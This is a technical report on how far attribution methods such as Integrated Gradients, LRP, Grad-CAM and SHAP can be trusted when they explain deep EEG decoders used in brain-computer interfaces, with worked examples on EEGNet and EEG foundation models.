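# Explaining deep EEG decoders in brain-computer interfaces: how far spatial and spectral attributions can be trusted

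## EEG signals, deep decoders and what an explanation claims

A brain-computer interface (BCI) measures brain activity and turns it, in near real time, into something a person can use, such as a letter on a screen, the motion of a wheelchair or feedback during stroke rehabilitation. Many interfaces rely on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. A trained model, the decoder, maps a short segment of the recording to a class, such as imagined movement of the left or right hand. Engineers used to choose the decoder's electrodes, frequency bands and features by hand. Neural networks now learn them from the nearly raw signal, but what they have learned is hard to inspect directly. Attribution methods are meant to recover it by scoring each electrode and time sample for its contribution to the decoder's output. Researchers often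 draw these scores as a coloured map of the head. What they can conclude from the map depends first on what an electrode measures.

### What an electrode records

EEG signals come from the postsynaptic potentials of pyramidal neurons in the cortex, the small voltages that arise where one cell receives input from another. A single cell's potentials are far too weak to detect on the scalp. Large populations active in synchrony produce a signal of 5 to 300 microvolts, according to *Source-level motion artifact suppression in wearable electrodes*, a 2026 review.

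An amplifier can only measure a voltage between two points. The number it stores for electrode $i$ at time $t$ is therefore a difference,

$$x_i(t) = \varphi_i(t) - \varphi_r(t),$$

where $\varphi_i$ is the potential under the electrode and $\varphi_r$ the potential at a reference electrode, often on the nose, behind an ear or at the top of the head. Ideally the reference would be electrically silent, but Puce and Hämäläinen (2017), in *A Review of Issues Related to Data Acquisition and Analysis in EEG/MEG*, point out that the body offers no such place. Whatever the reference picks up enters every channel with its sign reversed. Analysts can change the reference afterwards, for example by subtracting the mean of all electrodes at each instant (the common average reference), though this leaves a little of every electrode in every other. So a score for one electrode is always, strictly, a score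 for a comparison between that electrode and something else.

Electrode names follow the international 10–20 system and its denser extensions. Letters give the region (Fp for the forehead, F frontal, C central, P parietal, O occipital, T temporal). Odd numbers are on the left, even numbers are on the right, and z marks the midline. C3 and C4, the most important electrodes in this report, sit roughly over the hand areas of the left and right motor cortex.

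The electric field of each source in the brain spreads through the surrounding tissue and fluid, the skull and the skin before it reaches any electrode, and it weakens and blurs on the way. This spread is volume conduction. It is linear, so one can write the recording as a sum over sources,

$$x_i(t) = \sum_k a_{ik}\, s_k(t) + \varepsilon_i(t),$$

with $s_k$ the activity of source $k$, $a_{ik}$ the strength and sign with which it arrives at electrode $i$, and $\varepsilon_i$ noise. Two sources can cancel at one electrode and reinforce each other at the next. Neighbouring electrodes record much the same mixture, and there is no unique way back from the mixture to the sources. Without volume conduction there would be nothing to record on the scalp at all, as *Which Reference Should We Use for EEG and ERP practice?* notes, and because of it the recording cannot settle where the activity came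 from. A peak at C3 on a scalp map does not by itself place anything in the cortex under C3.

Electrodes also pick up electrical activity from sources other than the brain, and these artefacts are often orders of magnitude larger than the signal. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, a 2026 expert review of EEG combined with magnetic brain stimulation, describes where the main artefacts appear. The eye is a standing dipole, positive at the cornea and negative at the retina. During a blink the eyeballs roll upward and the electrodes on the forehead turn positive. A sideways glance makes the lateral electrodes positive on the side the eyes move towards and negative on the other, so a decoder that must tell left from right may use eye movements to do so. The muscles of the forehead and jaw produce activity that typically peaks between 100 and 150 Hz, above most of the EEG, but between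 20 and 100 Hz it can still be 10 to 200 times larger than the EEG, especially at lateral electrodes. Puce and Hämäläinen note that it can reach down into the beta and even the alpha band. The heart adds a waveform about once a second, most visible at the lowest electrodes, near the neck.

Analysts remove much of this with methods such as independent component analysis, which splits a recording into statistically independent parts so they can discard those that look like blinks or heartbeats. Some always remains, and the cleaning can also remove brain signal. A network trained on the cleaned data will use whatever helps it separate the classes.

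### Two families of task

Interfaces of this kind depend on one of two EEG features. Oscillatory interfaces use the power of particular frequency bands, and the others use evoked potentials, which are brain responses locked in time to an event or stimulus.

Motor imagery belongs to the first group. When a person imagines moving a hand, the mu rhythm (8–13 Hz) and the beta rhythm (13–30 Hz) weaken over the sensorimotor cortex of the opposite hemisphere. Imagining the right hand lowers the power near C3, imagining the left hand lowers it near C4. The usual measure is the change relative to a reference period,

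$$100 \times \frac{P_{\text{task}} - P_{\text{ref}}}{P_{\text{ref}}},$$

where $P$ is the power in the band. A negative value goes by the name of event-related desynchronisation, a positive one by that of event-related synchronisation. The effect has no fixed waveform. A 10 Hz rhythm stands at a different point of its cycle in every trial, so if one averages the raw voltage over many trials the rhythm vanishes, whereas the average of its power survives. The moment at which the power drops also shifts between trials and between people.

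The signature is also weak. *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models* (Trocellier, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a data set of 87 people. In the original experiment, the classifier had recognised the imagined hand in 63.56% of cases on average, where chance is 50%, and individual accuracy ranged from chance to perfect. The band limits are conventions. Trocellier and colleagues put mu at 7–13 Hz and beta at 15–30 Hz, while other groups use narrower bands. Frequency alone does not identify the motor rhythm, because the alpha rhythm at the back of the head, which varies with visual processing, attention and fatigue, occupies almost the same range. A decoder that depends on 10 Hz activity may therefore depend on either rhythm. *Opposing cortical forces*, a 2026 paper on motor BCI training, separates the two by their place on the scalp and their function.

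Evoked potentials have a waveform that averaging across trials brings out, because activity without a fixed relation to the stimulus tends to cancel. The P300 is a large positive deflection over the parietal cortex about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus that is rare or that the person is looking for, and the rarer the target, the larger the response. *EEGNet* (Lawhern, Solon et al., 2018) used recordings from 15 people who watched two photographs a second, a fifth of them containing a vehicle or a person, and pressed a button whenever they saw one of these targets. The button press matters when explaining a decoder because target trials contain both a P300 and the rhythm changes of a hand movement, so a decoder can detect targets from electrodes over the motor cortex without using the P300.

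The error-related negativity (ERN) is an EEG response to a mistake. In the version that interfaces use, a person sees that the machine has misread them, and the EEG turns negative after roughly 350 milliseconds and positive after roughly 500. A system that detects this response can undo its last output. The source of the response is less clear. Researchers long assumed that a related potential, which appears about 100 milliseconds after a person's own error, came from the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. Puce and Hämäläinen cite combined electric and magnetic recordings that suggest a source further back, in the posterior cingulate.

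The steady-state visual evoked potential (SSVEP) is the brain's response to a flickering light. A light that flashes at 12 Hz drives the visual cortex at 12 Hz, and the EEG at the back of the head shows a sharp peak at that frequency and usually at its multiples. An interface can give each option on a screen its own flicker rate and infer from the spectrum which one the user is looking at. The SSVEP is therefore an evoked response with a spectral signature, which is much narrower and easier to predict than that of motor imagery.

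### One segment through EEGNet

EEGNet is a small convolutional network, which slides short sets of learned weights along its input. Lawhern and colleagues built it to handle both groups of task with one design, and it remains a standard baseline. One second of data from the photograph experiment has 128 samples from each of 64 electrodes, already filtered to 1–40 Hz. EEGNet-8,2, which has eight temporal filters and two spatial filters for each, processes it as follows.

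| Step | Operation | Size of the output | Trainable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | one segment | 64 electrodes × 128 samples | – |
| Temporal filters | 8 filters, each half a second long, applied to every electrode alike | 8 × 64 × 128 | 512 |
| Spatial filters | 2 for each temporal filter, one weight per electrode | 16 series × 128 samples | 1,024 |
| First pooling | non-linear function, then the mean of every 4 samples | 16 × 32 | 0 |
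| Separable convolution | a half-second summary of each series, then 16 mixtures of the summaries | 16 × 32 | 512 |
| Second pooling | non-linear function, then the mean of every 8 samples | 16 × 4 | 0 |
| Classifier | weighted sum of the 64 remaining numbers for each class | 2 | 130 |

Another 80 parameters rescale the signal between steps, bringing the total to 2,258. DeepConvNet, a more general convolutional network that Lawhern and colleagues trained on the same data, has 174,127 parameters.

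A temporal filter is a short waveform that slides along a channel and gives a large output wherever the signal resembles it, so a filter shaped like a 12 Hz wave passes 12 Hz activity and suppresses other frequencies. A spatial filter then combines the 64 filtered channels into one series, $\sum_i w_i h_i(t)$, where $h_i$ is the filtered signal at electrode $i$ and $w_i$ is its learned weight. With a positive weight at C3 and a negative one at C4, it would return the difference between the two sides of the motor cortex. Each spatial filter works on the output of a single temporal filter, so it is specific to a frequency range, much as in filter-bank common spatial patterns, the hand-built method that preceded such networks in motor imagery.

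All the steps so far are linear. The network then applies the exponential linear unit (ELU), which leaves positive values unchanged and compresses negative ones, so large downward swings count for less than large upward ones. Averaged over a cycle or more, the output grows with an oscillation's amplitude regardless of its phase, so later layers can respond to power as well as to waveforms. The pooling steps shorten the series from 128 samples to 4. The classifier then computes two weighted sums of the remaining values and converts them into probabilities with the softmax function.

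The input has axes for electrodes and time but none for frequency. The coefficients of the network's temporal filters determine which frequencies it emphasizes, the weights of its spatial filters do the same for electrodes, and later layers mix the results. An attribution map that scores electrodes and time samples can be summed over time and plotted on the scalp, but finding out which frequencies mattered takes further analysis.

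EEG foundation models are large networks trained on many EEG recordings before being adapted to a task. Most of them cut each electrode's signal into short patches and turn every patch into a token, a vector of numbers that also encodes where and when the patch was recorded. Attention layers then update each token with a weighted average of the others. They compute the weights afresh for every segment, so the way electrodes combine varies with the input, whereas EEGNet's spatial filters stay fixed after training. Pretraining needs no task labels. LaBraM, for example, learns to predict hidden tokens. *Beyond Accuracy* (Širca, Alimardani and colleagues, 2026) compared six foundation models, with between 3 and 69 million parameters, against an EEGNet with 3,400. The largest, REVE, was pretrained on more than 60,000 hours of EEG from 25,000 people. Across ten data sets, average balanced accuracy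 (the mean of the accuracies for each class) was 0.647 for EEGNet and 0.707 for the best model, NeuroRVQ, while one of the six, BIOT, failed to learn almost every task. BrainOmni compresses the electrodes into a fixed set of abstract variables before applying attention. It produced the most diffuse attribution maps, and Širca and colleagues suspect that the compression is one cause.

### Three claims behind one map

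An attribution map for a motor imagery decoder might highlight electrode C3. A reader could conclude that the decoder uses the signal there, that it works as a neurophysiologist would expect, or that activity at C3 differs between imagined left- and right-hand movements. Each of these claims can be true while the others are false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The claim that the decoder uses a signal concerns faithfulness, the degree to which an attribution reflects what the decoder relies on. The evidence must come from the decoder, for example by altering the signal at C3 and checking whether the output changes. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) observe in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* that the field has no single definition of faithfulness. Most people take it to mean that removing an important feature should make the model's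 predictions worse.

Whether an expert would expect C3 is a question of plausibility, which is judged against the literature, and the literature is not uniform. For the P300, Lawhern and colleagues expect the parietal cortex, while Širca and colleagues, following the publishers of their data, mark a group of electrodes further back, down to the occipital midline. The same map could therefore be plausible by one of these standards but not the other.

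Researchers have also inferred too much from plausible maps. In 2018 Lawhern and colleagues computed relevance scores for a decoder of finger movements and displayed three test trials. In the two that the network classified correctly and with high confidence, relevance lay over the motor cortex opposite the moving finger. In the third, which it misclassified with low confidence, relevance was scattered. From this and similar analyses they inferred that artefacts and noise did not explain the network's accuracy. This argument assumes that plausible maps are faithful, and few displayed trials support it. A map can look right because the attribution method tends to favour strong central signals, or because the decoder uses an artefact as well as the motor cortex. Širca and colleagues are more careful and call plausible maps necessary but not sufficient for trustworthy decoding. Even so, plausibility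 is necessary only for trust in the decoder, not for trust in the explanation. If a decoder relies on eye blinks, a faithful map peaks at the forehead, and a map that highlighted the motor cortex instead would be misleading.

The claim that C3 carries information about the task is about the recordings, so one can check it without a decoder by testing whether the signal there differs between the classes. Wilming and colleagues base their definition of importance on this idea, counting a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. An electrode can meet this condition even if no expert would pick it. Trocellier and colleagues trained two deep decoders on motor imagery, once with an input window that included the appearance of the arrow telling people which hand to imagine moving, and once with a window that excluded it. Accuracy was higher when the window included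 the arrow's appearance, and the attribution maps then favoured early activity at parietal electrodes, most likely the visual response to the arrow. That activity distinguished left from right trials, and the decoders appear to have used it, but it is not motor imagery.

In the remaining case, the decoder uses an electrode that carries no information about the task. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives a two-electrode example. Electrode 1 records the signal of interest plus a strong heartbeat, $x_1 = s + d$, and electrode 2 records only the heartbeat, $x_2 = d$. Suppose $s$ is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the heartbeat contributes 5 at some instant. Electrode 1 then reads 6 or 4, electrode 2 reads 5 in both cases, and the difference $x_1 - x_2$ is exactly +1 or −1. The best decoder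 therefore gives the two electrodes equal and opposite weights. Without electrode 2, the heartbeat swamps the signal, so a faithful attribution has to score electrode 2 highly even though its reading is the same for both classes. Electrode 2 is a suppressor channel, useful only because it cancels noise in electrode 1.

Given the value of $x_1$, the value of $x_2$ determines the class, so electrode 2 does carry information in the statistical sense. That matters to someone who wants to know whether the decoder will keep working if electrode 2 falls off. It doesn't help the surgeon whom Haufe and colleagues imagine, who must decide where to cut without damaging a brain function. The weights would lead the surgeon to a place where the function leaves no trace. Their example is linear, but they warn that non-linear models have the same problem.

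## How attribution methods score an EEG input

In the heartbeat example, the decoder's weights, +1 for one electrode and −1 for the other, explained its output. A deep decoder has no such fixed weight for each electrode, because the effect of a voltage at C3 depends on what the other electrodes record at that moment and on whether a unit in a later layer has saturated. An attribution method still divides the output among the inputs by a rule, and different rules can give different answers for the same decoder and trial.

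Let $X$ be an input with $C$ electrodes and $T$ samples, and let $f(X)$ be a single number, the decoder's score for one class. An attribution map is an array $R$ of the same shape as $X$, in which $R_{it}$ is the score of electrode $i$ at sample $t$. The map for the one-second EEGNet segment has 64 × 128 = 8,192 scores. Summing over time gives one value per electrode, $s_i = \sum_t R_{it}$, and summing over electrodes gives one value per sample. Maps for foundation models are often coarser. *EEG-Xplain* (Ma and Wang, 2026), a framework that runs six attribution methods on such models, keeps one score per electrode and patch.

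The choice of $f$ affects the result. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, uses the logit, which is the class score before the softmax. Others use the probability. With two classes, the gradient of the probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the difference between the logits. At $p = 0.99$ that factor is about 0.01, so the trials on which the decoder is most confident contribute almost nothing to an average of probability gradients.

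### Three maps of one small decoder

The cheapest map is the plain gradient, $R_{it} = \partial f / \partial x_{it}$, which measures how fast the output changes when one voltage changes slightly. It takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the voltage itself, $R_{it} = x_{it}\,\partial f/\partial x_{it}$, at the same cost. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, needs a second input for comparison, the baseline $X'$. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the trial:

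$$R_{it} = (x_{it} - x'_{it}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(X' + \alpha (X - X')\big)}{\partial x_{it}}\, d\alpha .$$

In practice one replaces the integral by a sum over 20 to 300 steps, each with its own forward and backward pass.

A decoder with two electrodes and three samples is small enough to work through by hand. It subtracts C4 from C3 at each sample, applies the ELU that EEGNet also uses, and adds up the results:

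$$f(X) = \sum_{t=1}^{3} \mathrm{ELU}(x_{\mathrm{C3},t} - x_{\mathrm{C4},t}), \qquad \mathrm{ELU}(z) = \begin{cases} z & z > 0 \\ e^{z} - 1 & z \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose C3 records 3, −1, −2 and C4 records 1, 1, −2. Both channels have a mean of zero, as filtered EEG roughly does. The differences C3 − C4 are 2, −2 and 0. The ELU turns these into 2, −0.865 and 0, and the output is their sum, 1.135.

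The gradient depends on the slope of the ELU at each difference, which is 1 at 2, $e^{-2} = 0.135$ at −2, and 1 at 0. C3 enters the difference with a plus sign and C4 with a minus sign, which gives the first row below. Multiplying the gradient by the voltages gives the second row. For Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros, the difference at the second sample moves from 0 to −2, and the average slope along that path is $\int_0^1 e^{-2\alpha} d\alpha = 0.432$. At the other two samples the slope stays at 1.

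| Method | C3, t=1 | C3, t=2 | C3, t=3 | C4, t=1 | C4, t=2 | C4, t=3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0.135 | 1 | −1 | −0.135 | −1 | 0 |
| Gradient × input | 3 | −0.135 | −2 | −1 | −0.135 | 2 | 1.729 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | −0.432 | −2 | −1 | −0.432 | 2 | 1.135 |

The gradient scores sample 3 as highly as sample 1, although the two voltages at sample 3 cancel and add nothing to the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) calls the gradient a local attribution because it measures sensitivity around the trial. The other two rows are global attributions, which measure what the recorded voltages contributed. If a decoder gives a forehead electrode a small weight and a blink artefact of 100 microvolts arrives there, the gradient stays small while gradient × input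 becomes large.

Gradient × input can be inaccurate under saturation. At sample 2 the ELU has nearly flattened out, so its slope there understates how far the voltages pulled the output down. Gradient × input gives a total of −0.271 at that sample, but the real contribution is −0.865. Only the Integrated Gradients row sums to the output minus the output at the baseline, $f(X) - f(X')$, a property that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan call completeness. Gradient × input can also overstate contributions. In a decoder that computes power by squaring a filtered signal, its attributions sum to exactly twice the output.

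### Signed and unsigned scores

In the same table, how the electrodes compare depends on whether the scores keep their signs. The Integrated Gradients scores sum to 0.568 for both C3 and C4, so a signed scalp map would show them as equal. The absolute values sum to 5.432 for C3 and 3.432 for C4, so C3 stands out. Much of the difference between the two summaries comes from sample 3, where the electrodes recorded the same voltage but received scores of −2 and +2. The signed total hides this cancellation, while the absolute total counts it as importance.

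Lawhern and colleagues keep the sign of relevance scores, treating positive scores as evidence for the class and negative scores as evidence against it. Saliency maps, the older form of the gradient method, take absolute values, which merges support and opposition. Ancona and colleagues left them out of their comparison for that reason. Širca and colleagues compute signed maps, scale each trial by the 99th percentile of its absolute scores, and then average the absolute scores over time, trials and test folds. Their scalp maps therefore show the strength of an electrode's contribution to the decision but not its direction. They also use only correctly classified trials from the most confident quarter, so the maps give little information about the models' errors.

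Signs can vary between training runs even when the attribution method preserves them. Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026), in *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, trained the foundation model LaBraM five times per task. The pattern of electrodes was nearly the same in each run, but the signs were sometimes reversed, so they interpreted only the magnitude. The reversals possibly occur because their decoder has a single logit whose sign determines the decision, and the attribution scores add up roughly to that logit. A map averaged over trials of both classes then takes the sign of the average logit, which may well differ between runs.

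### What a baseline of zeros means for EEG

Most implementations use zeros as the baseline. This is a known problem for images because zero is black, and black pixels are part of the picture. Sarpong and Commey list the mean of the data as an alternative, and also the expected baseline, which averages the attributions over many real trials used as baselines. For EEG, using the mean often changes little. Filtering removes the constant part of each channel, and a rhythm without a fixed phase averages out, so the mean trial in motor imagery is close to zero. Evoked potentials remain after averaging, so their mean trial is not close to zero.

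An oscillating EEG signal passes through zero several times a second, but a full second of zeros looks like an electrode at the same potential as the reference, or one whose amplifier has failed. Integrated Gradients scales the trial between its full amplitude and an all-zero baseline without changing its shape. Small reductions are tolerable because amplitudes differ between people anyway, but inputs near the baseline are far from anything in the training data.

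For motor imagery, the flat line is also a problem because it is not neutral between the classes. Consider a decoder whose score for the right hand is the mu power at C4 minus the mu power at C3. At rest, both are 4 units. During imagined movement of the right hand, C3 falls to 1 and C4 stays at 4, so the score is 3. From a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives C4 a total of +4 and C3 a total of −1. The map therefore highlights the hemisphere where power did not change and marks C3 as evidence against the right hand. From a baseline recorded at rest, C3 receives +3 and C4 receives 0. Both maps are complete and correct for the decoder. They differ because zero power amounts to 100% desynchronisation in both hemispheres, and C3 has more power than that but less than it has at rest.

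Networks may also respond to the zeros themselves. Širca and colleagues silenced each electrode with 50% probability at test time. When they replaced the missing signals with zeros, balanced accuracy fell by an average of 12.8 percentage points over eight data sets for BrainOmni and 11.9 for NeuroRVQ. When they removed the electrodes from the input instead, it fell by 2.4 and 4.8 points. Most of the loss therefore came from the zeros rather than the missing information, and any attribution that compares a trial with zeros mixes the two effects.

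No single baseline works in every case. A rest recording suits motor imagery if one exists for that person and session. To score a frequency band, Ma and Wang use the trial itself with that band filtered out. The meaning of a score depends on the baseline, so a map cannot be interpreted unless its baseline is stated.

### DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

DeepLIFT replaces the many steps of Integrated Gradients by one comparison. It runs the baseline through the network once and stores the value of every unit. On the way back, wherever the chain rule would use the slope of a non-linear function $a$, it uses a ratio of differences,

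$$m = \frac{a(z) - a(z')}{z - z'},$$

where $z$ is the input to the unit for the trial and $z'$ its input for the baseline. This is the Rescale rule, which Lawhern and colleagues applied to EEGNet with a reference of zeros. At sample 2 of the small decoder the ratio is −0.865 / −2 = 0.432, the same as the average slope in Integrated Gradients. With one non-linear layer the two methods always agree. In deeper networks DeepLIFT is an approximation, which Ancona and colleagues found to be close for simple models and poor for networks that multiply signals together.

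Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts at the output, gives the chosen class a relevance equal to its score, and passes this quantity down layer by layer. Each unit $j$ distributes its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its activation. If $z_{ij} = w_{ij}x_i$ is the contribution of input $i$ and $b_j$ is the unit's additive constant, or bias, the $\varepsilon$-rule reads

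$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j} + b_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\cdot)}\; r_j ,$$

with the sign taken from the sum in front of it. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. In the small decoder, the unit at sample 1 has relevance 2 and inputs that contributed 3 and −1, so C3 receives 3 and C4 receives −1. At sample 2 each electrode receives half of −0.865. At sample 3 the contributions −2 and +2 cancel, the unit's relevance is 0, and both electrodes receive 0, where Integrated Gradients gave −2 and +2. Had C3 recorded −1.9 instead of −2, LRP would have returned −1.9 and +2. This jump is the method's weak point: the scores depend on the stabiliser wherever large contributions nearly cancel, and neighbouring EEG electrodes nearly cancel all the time.

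Other rules reduce this problem. The $\gamma$-rule gives extra weight to positive contributions, and the $w^2$-rule ignores the input values and distributes relevance by squared weights. Analysts often combine several rules in one network. This still takes only one forward and one backward pass, but the choice of combination also changes the map.

Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP with the $\varepsilon$-rule equals the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio $a(z)/z$ replaces the slope of each non-linear function. For a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero, that ratio is 1 or 0, the same as the slope. In a network whose only non-linear functions are ReLUs, LRP therefore equals gradient × input. Sarpong and Commey add the condition that the network has no biases, but the proof does not need it. If the network has no biases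 and its non-linear functions pass through the origin, LRP also equals DeepLIFT with a baseline of zeros. For functions that do not pass through the origin, such as the sigmoid, the ratio becomes very large near zero, and Ancona and colleagues obtained meaningless maps.

EEGNet falls between these cases. The ELU passes through the origin and its ratio stays between 0 and 1, so LRP remains stable, but the ratio differs from the slope for negative values, so LRP and gradient × input give different maps. EEGNet also contains batch normalisation, which computes $\gamma (z - \mu)/\sigma + \beta$ with learned $\gamma$ and $\beta$ and accounts for the 80 rescaling parameters in the earlier example. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the current batch, so a map computed in that mode would change with the other trials in the batch. Analysts therefore have to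 fix both numbers first. The layer is then linear apart from a constant, which acts as a bias. As a result, a trial of zeros produces non-zero values inside the network, DeepLIFT and LRP give different maps, and some of the LRP relevance goes to the constants instead of the electrodes.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan require an attribution method to give the same map to any two networks that compute the same function. DeepLIFT and the standard forms of LRP do not meet this requirement. Both use average slopes, for which the chain rule does not hold in general, so their maps depend on how the network divides its computation among units. Retraining EEGNet with an extra layer could change the LRP map even if every prediction stayed the same. Sarpong and Commey state that both methods meet the requirement, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023)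 correctly reports that Sundararajan and his co-authors had shown the opposite.

### Attention layers

An attention layer computes averages $\sum_j A_j v_j$ in which both the weights $A_j$ and the values $v_j$ depend on the input. The weights alone are a poor explanation of a prediction because, as Sarpong and Commey note, different sets of attention weights can lead to nearly identical predictions. The usual LRP rules do not apply because they assume fixed weights. Gradient × input can be computed, but for a product $ab$ it credits $ab$ to each factor and so counts the product twice.

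AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, adds rules for these operations. It splits the relevance of a product equally between its factors, handles the softmax inside attention with a first-order Taylor approximation, and passes relevance unchanged through activation functions and normalisation layers. It keeps the $\varepsilon$-rule for linear layers. With these rules, the scores again add up approximately to the output, and computing them takes a single backward pass.

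Small denominators are still a problem for this method. Širca and colleagues could use it on LaBraM, REVE, CBraMod and EEGNet, but not on NeuroRVQ or BrainOmni. NeuroRVQ's first layers produce token values of around 0.01, and dividing by them multiplied the relevance about a hundredfold in each attention block, so that no spatial pattern remained after twelve blocks. BrainOmni replaces continuous values with entries from a fixed codebook, and this step blocks the backward pass of relevance. They used gradient × input for these two models instead. On the other four models, both methods gave similar scalp maps. This is reassuring about gradient × input in general, but it doesn't show that the maps for NeuroRVQ and BrainOmni are right.

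### Grad-CAM and the loss of electrodes

Grad-CAM scores positions in a layer inside the network instead of positions in the input. Researchers developed it for image networks and usually apply it to the last convolutional layer. If $A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map of that layer, the method averages the gradient of the output over all positions $p$ in the map to obtain one weight $\alpha_k$, and then combines the maps:

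$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{|A^k|}\sum_{p} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_p}.$$

Grad-CAM requires one forward pass and one backward pass to the chosen layer. Its final ReLU removes evidence against the class, so the map shows only positive evidence. The map's values do not sum to the model's output.

Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer of EEGNet can show when the input mattered but not at which electrodes. In an image network, a position in the last layer still corresponds to a region of the picture, but EEGNet's spatial filters merge all 64 channels in the second step. Its last convolutional layer holds 16 series of 32 time steps, so a Grad-CAM map stretched over the head would colour every electrode alike. Širca and colleagues list a Grad-CAM analysis of EEGNet at this layer, which has no electrode axis in the standard design.

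Applying Grad-CAM earlier, to the output of the temporal filters, restores the electrodes, but the method still averages the gradients over each feature map to get its weight $\alpha_k$. Spatial filters typically subtract some electrodes from others, so positive and negative gradients cancel in this average. If the input of the small decoder is treated as its only feature map, the six gradients average to 0 and the Grad-CAM map is zero everywhere, although the decoder uses both electrodes. A variant, HiResCAM, avoids this by multiplying each value by its own gradient, which makes it gradient × input at an inner layer.

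Foundation models with one token per electrode and patch keep the electrode labels, but by the last block, repeated attention has mixed information from all over the head into the token labelled C3, for example. Ma and Wang blame the missing spatial correspondence for Grad-CAM's poor results in their tests. BrainOmni's transformer works on 16 abstract variables instead of electrodes, so Širca and colleagues could not draw a Grad-CAM scalp map for it.

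### Occlusion, LIME and SHAP

The remaining methods need no access to the inside of the network. They change the input and record the output. Occlusion removes one part $p$, such as an electrode or a stretch of time, and takes the difference,

$$R_p = f(X) - f(X_{\text{without } p}).$$

Occlusion needs one forward pass for each part it removes, which means 64 passes for the electrodes of a dense cap and 8,192 for the individual samples of the one-second segment. It also tests each part alone, so if two neighbouring electrodes record the same source and the decoder can use either, removing one changes the output little and both receive low scores. Ancona and colleagues found that occlusion is best at identifying the few most important inputs, while Integrated Gradients better captures the combined effect of many inputs.

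LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) removes many random combinations of parts and fits a simple model to the results. Let $z$ be a list of ones and zeros marking which parts remain, and $X_z$ the input with the others removed. LIME finds the model $g$, usually linear, that minimises

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(X_z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g),$$

where $\pi$ gives more weight to inputs close to the original and $\Omega$ penalises complicated models. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions. The cost is one forward pass per random combination. The scores depend on how the analyst cuts the EEG into parts, on what replaces the removed ones, and on the weighting $\pi$, for which there is no standard value.

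SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) takes its rule from the theory of cooperative games, where the Shapley value divides a joint gain among players. Each part of the input is a player. Its score is the change in output when it joins, averaged over every possible set $S$ of parts already present:

$$R_p = \sum_{S \not\ni p} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{p\}) - v(S)\big],$$

with $d$ the number of parts and $v(S)$ the output when only the parts in $S$ are present. The scores add up to the output minus the output with every part absent. Exact computation requires $2^d$ outputs, which is 524,288 for 19 electrodes and out of the question for 64. KernelSHAP therefore estimates the values from a sample of sets, using the LIME regression with a particular choice of $\pi$.

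With zeros in place of an absent electrode, the small decoder outputs 1.135 when both electrodes are present, 1.503 with C3 alone, 0.736 with C4 alone, and 0 with neither. Occlusion scores an electrode by how much the output drops when it is removed, which gives 0.400 for C3 and −0.368 for C4. The Shapley values are 0.951 for C3 and 0.184 for C4. Integrated Gradients, summed over time, gave 0.568 to both. So for the same decoder, trial and baseline, correctly computed scores make C4 evidence against the class (occlusion), weak evidence for it (Shapley values), or as important as C3 (Integrated Gradients).

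The hard part of using SHAP is deciding what values to give the electrodes it treats as missing. One option is to take them from a baseline or from other trials, regardless of what the remaining electrodes show. Because volume conduction makes neighbouring electrodes record nearly the same signal, this produces scalp patterns that no head could generate. The other option is to choose values that fit the remaining electrodes. The inputs are then realistic, but an electrode that the decoder ignores can receive a high score merely because it predicts its neighbour. Sarpong and Commey describe a long dispute between the two positions. For EEG, the choice depends on whether one wants to know what the decoder uses or what a channel carries information about. The first option is better for judging faithfulness to the decoder, despite the unrealistic inputs.

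*Compensated Integrated Gradients for Reliable Explanation of Electroencephalogram Signal Classification* (Kawai, Tachikawa and colleagues, 2022) tries to use Shapley values to correct for the baseline in Integrated Gradients. The method computes both kinds of score for a few trials, ten in the experiments, and adds the difference to the Integrated Gradients scores of all other trials. This avoids most of the computation needed to sample Shapley values for every trial. The correction is sound if the network processes each electrode separately until a final weighted sum, because an electrode's total then depends only on the trial and the baseline. Decoders with spatial filters, such as EEGNet, combine electrodes in their second step, so they don't meet this condition. On recordings of sleep, alcoholism and epileptic seizures, Kawai and colleagues found their scores more reliable than plain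 Integrated Gradients, but they measured reliability as agreement with full Shapley sampling, which favours a correction made from Shapley values.

### From a two-layer network to foundation models

Sturm and colleagues (2016), in *Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Single-Trial EEG Classification*, were the first to apply LRP to EEG, using a two-layer network for motor imagery. They produced a relevance map for each trial and averaged it over time to obtain a scalp map, whereas earlier analyses had mostly shown one set of weights for all trials. This let them compare correctly and wrongly classified trials. In the wrongly classified trials, relevance at the back and front of the head led them to suspect visual activity and eye movements.

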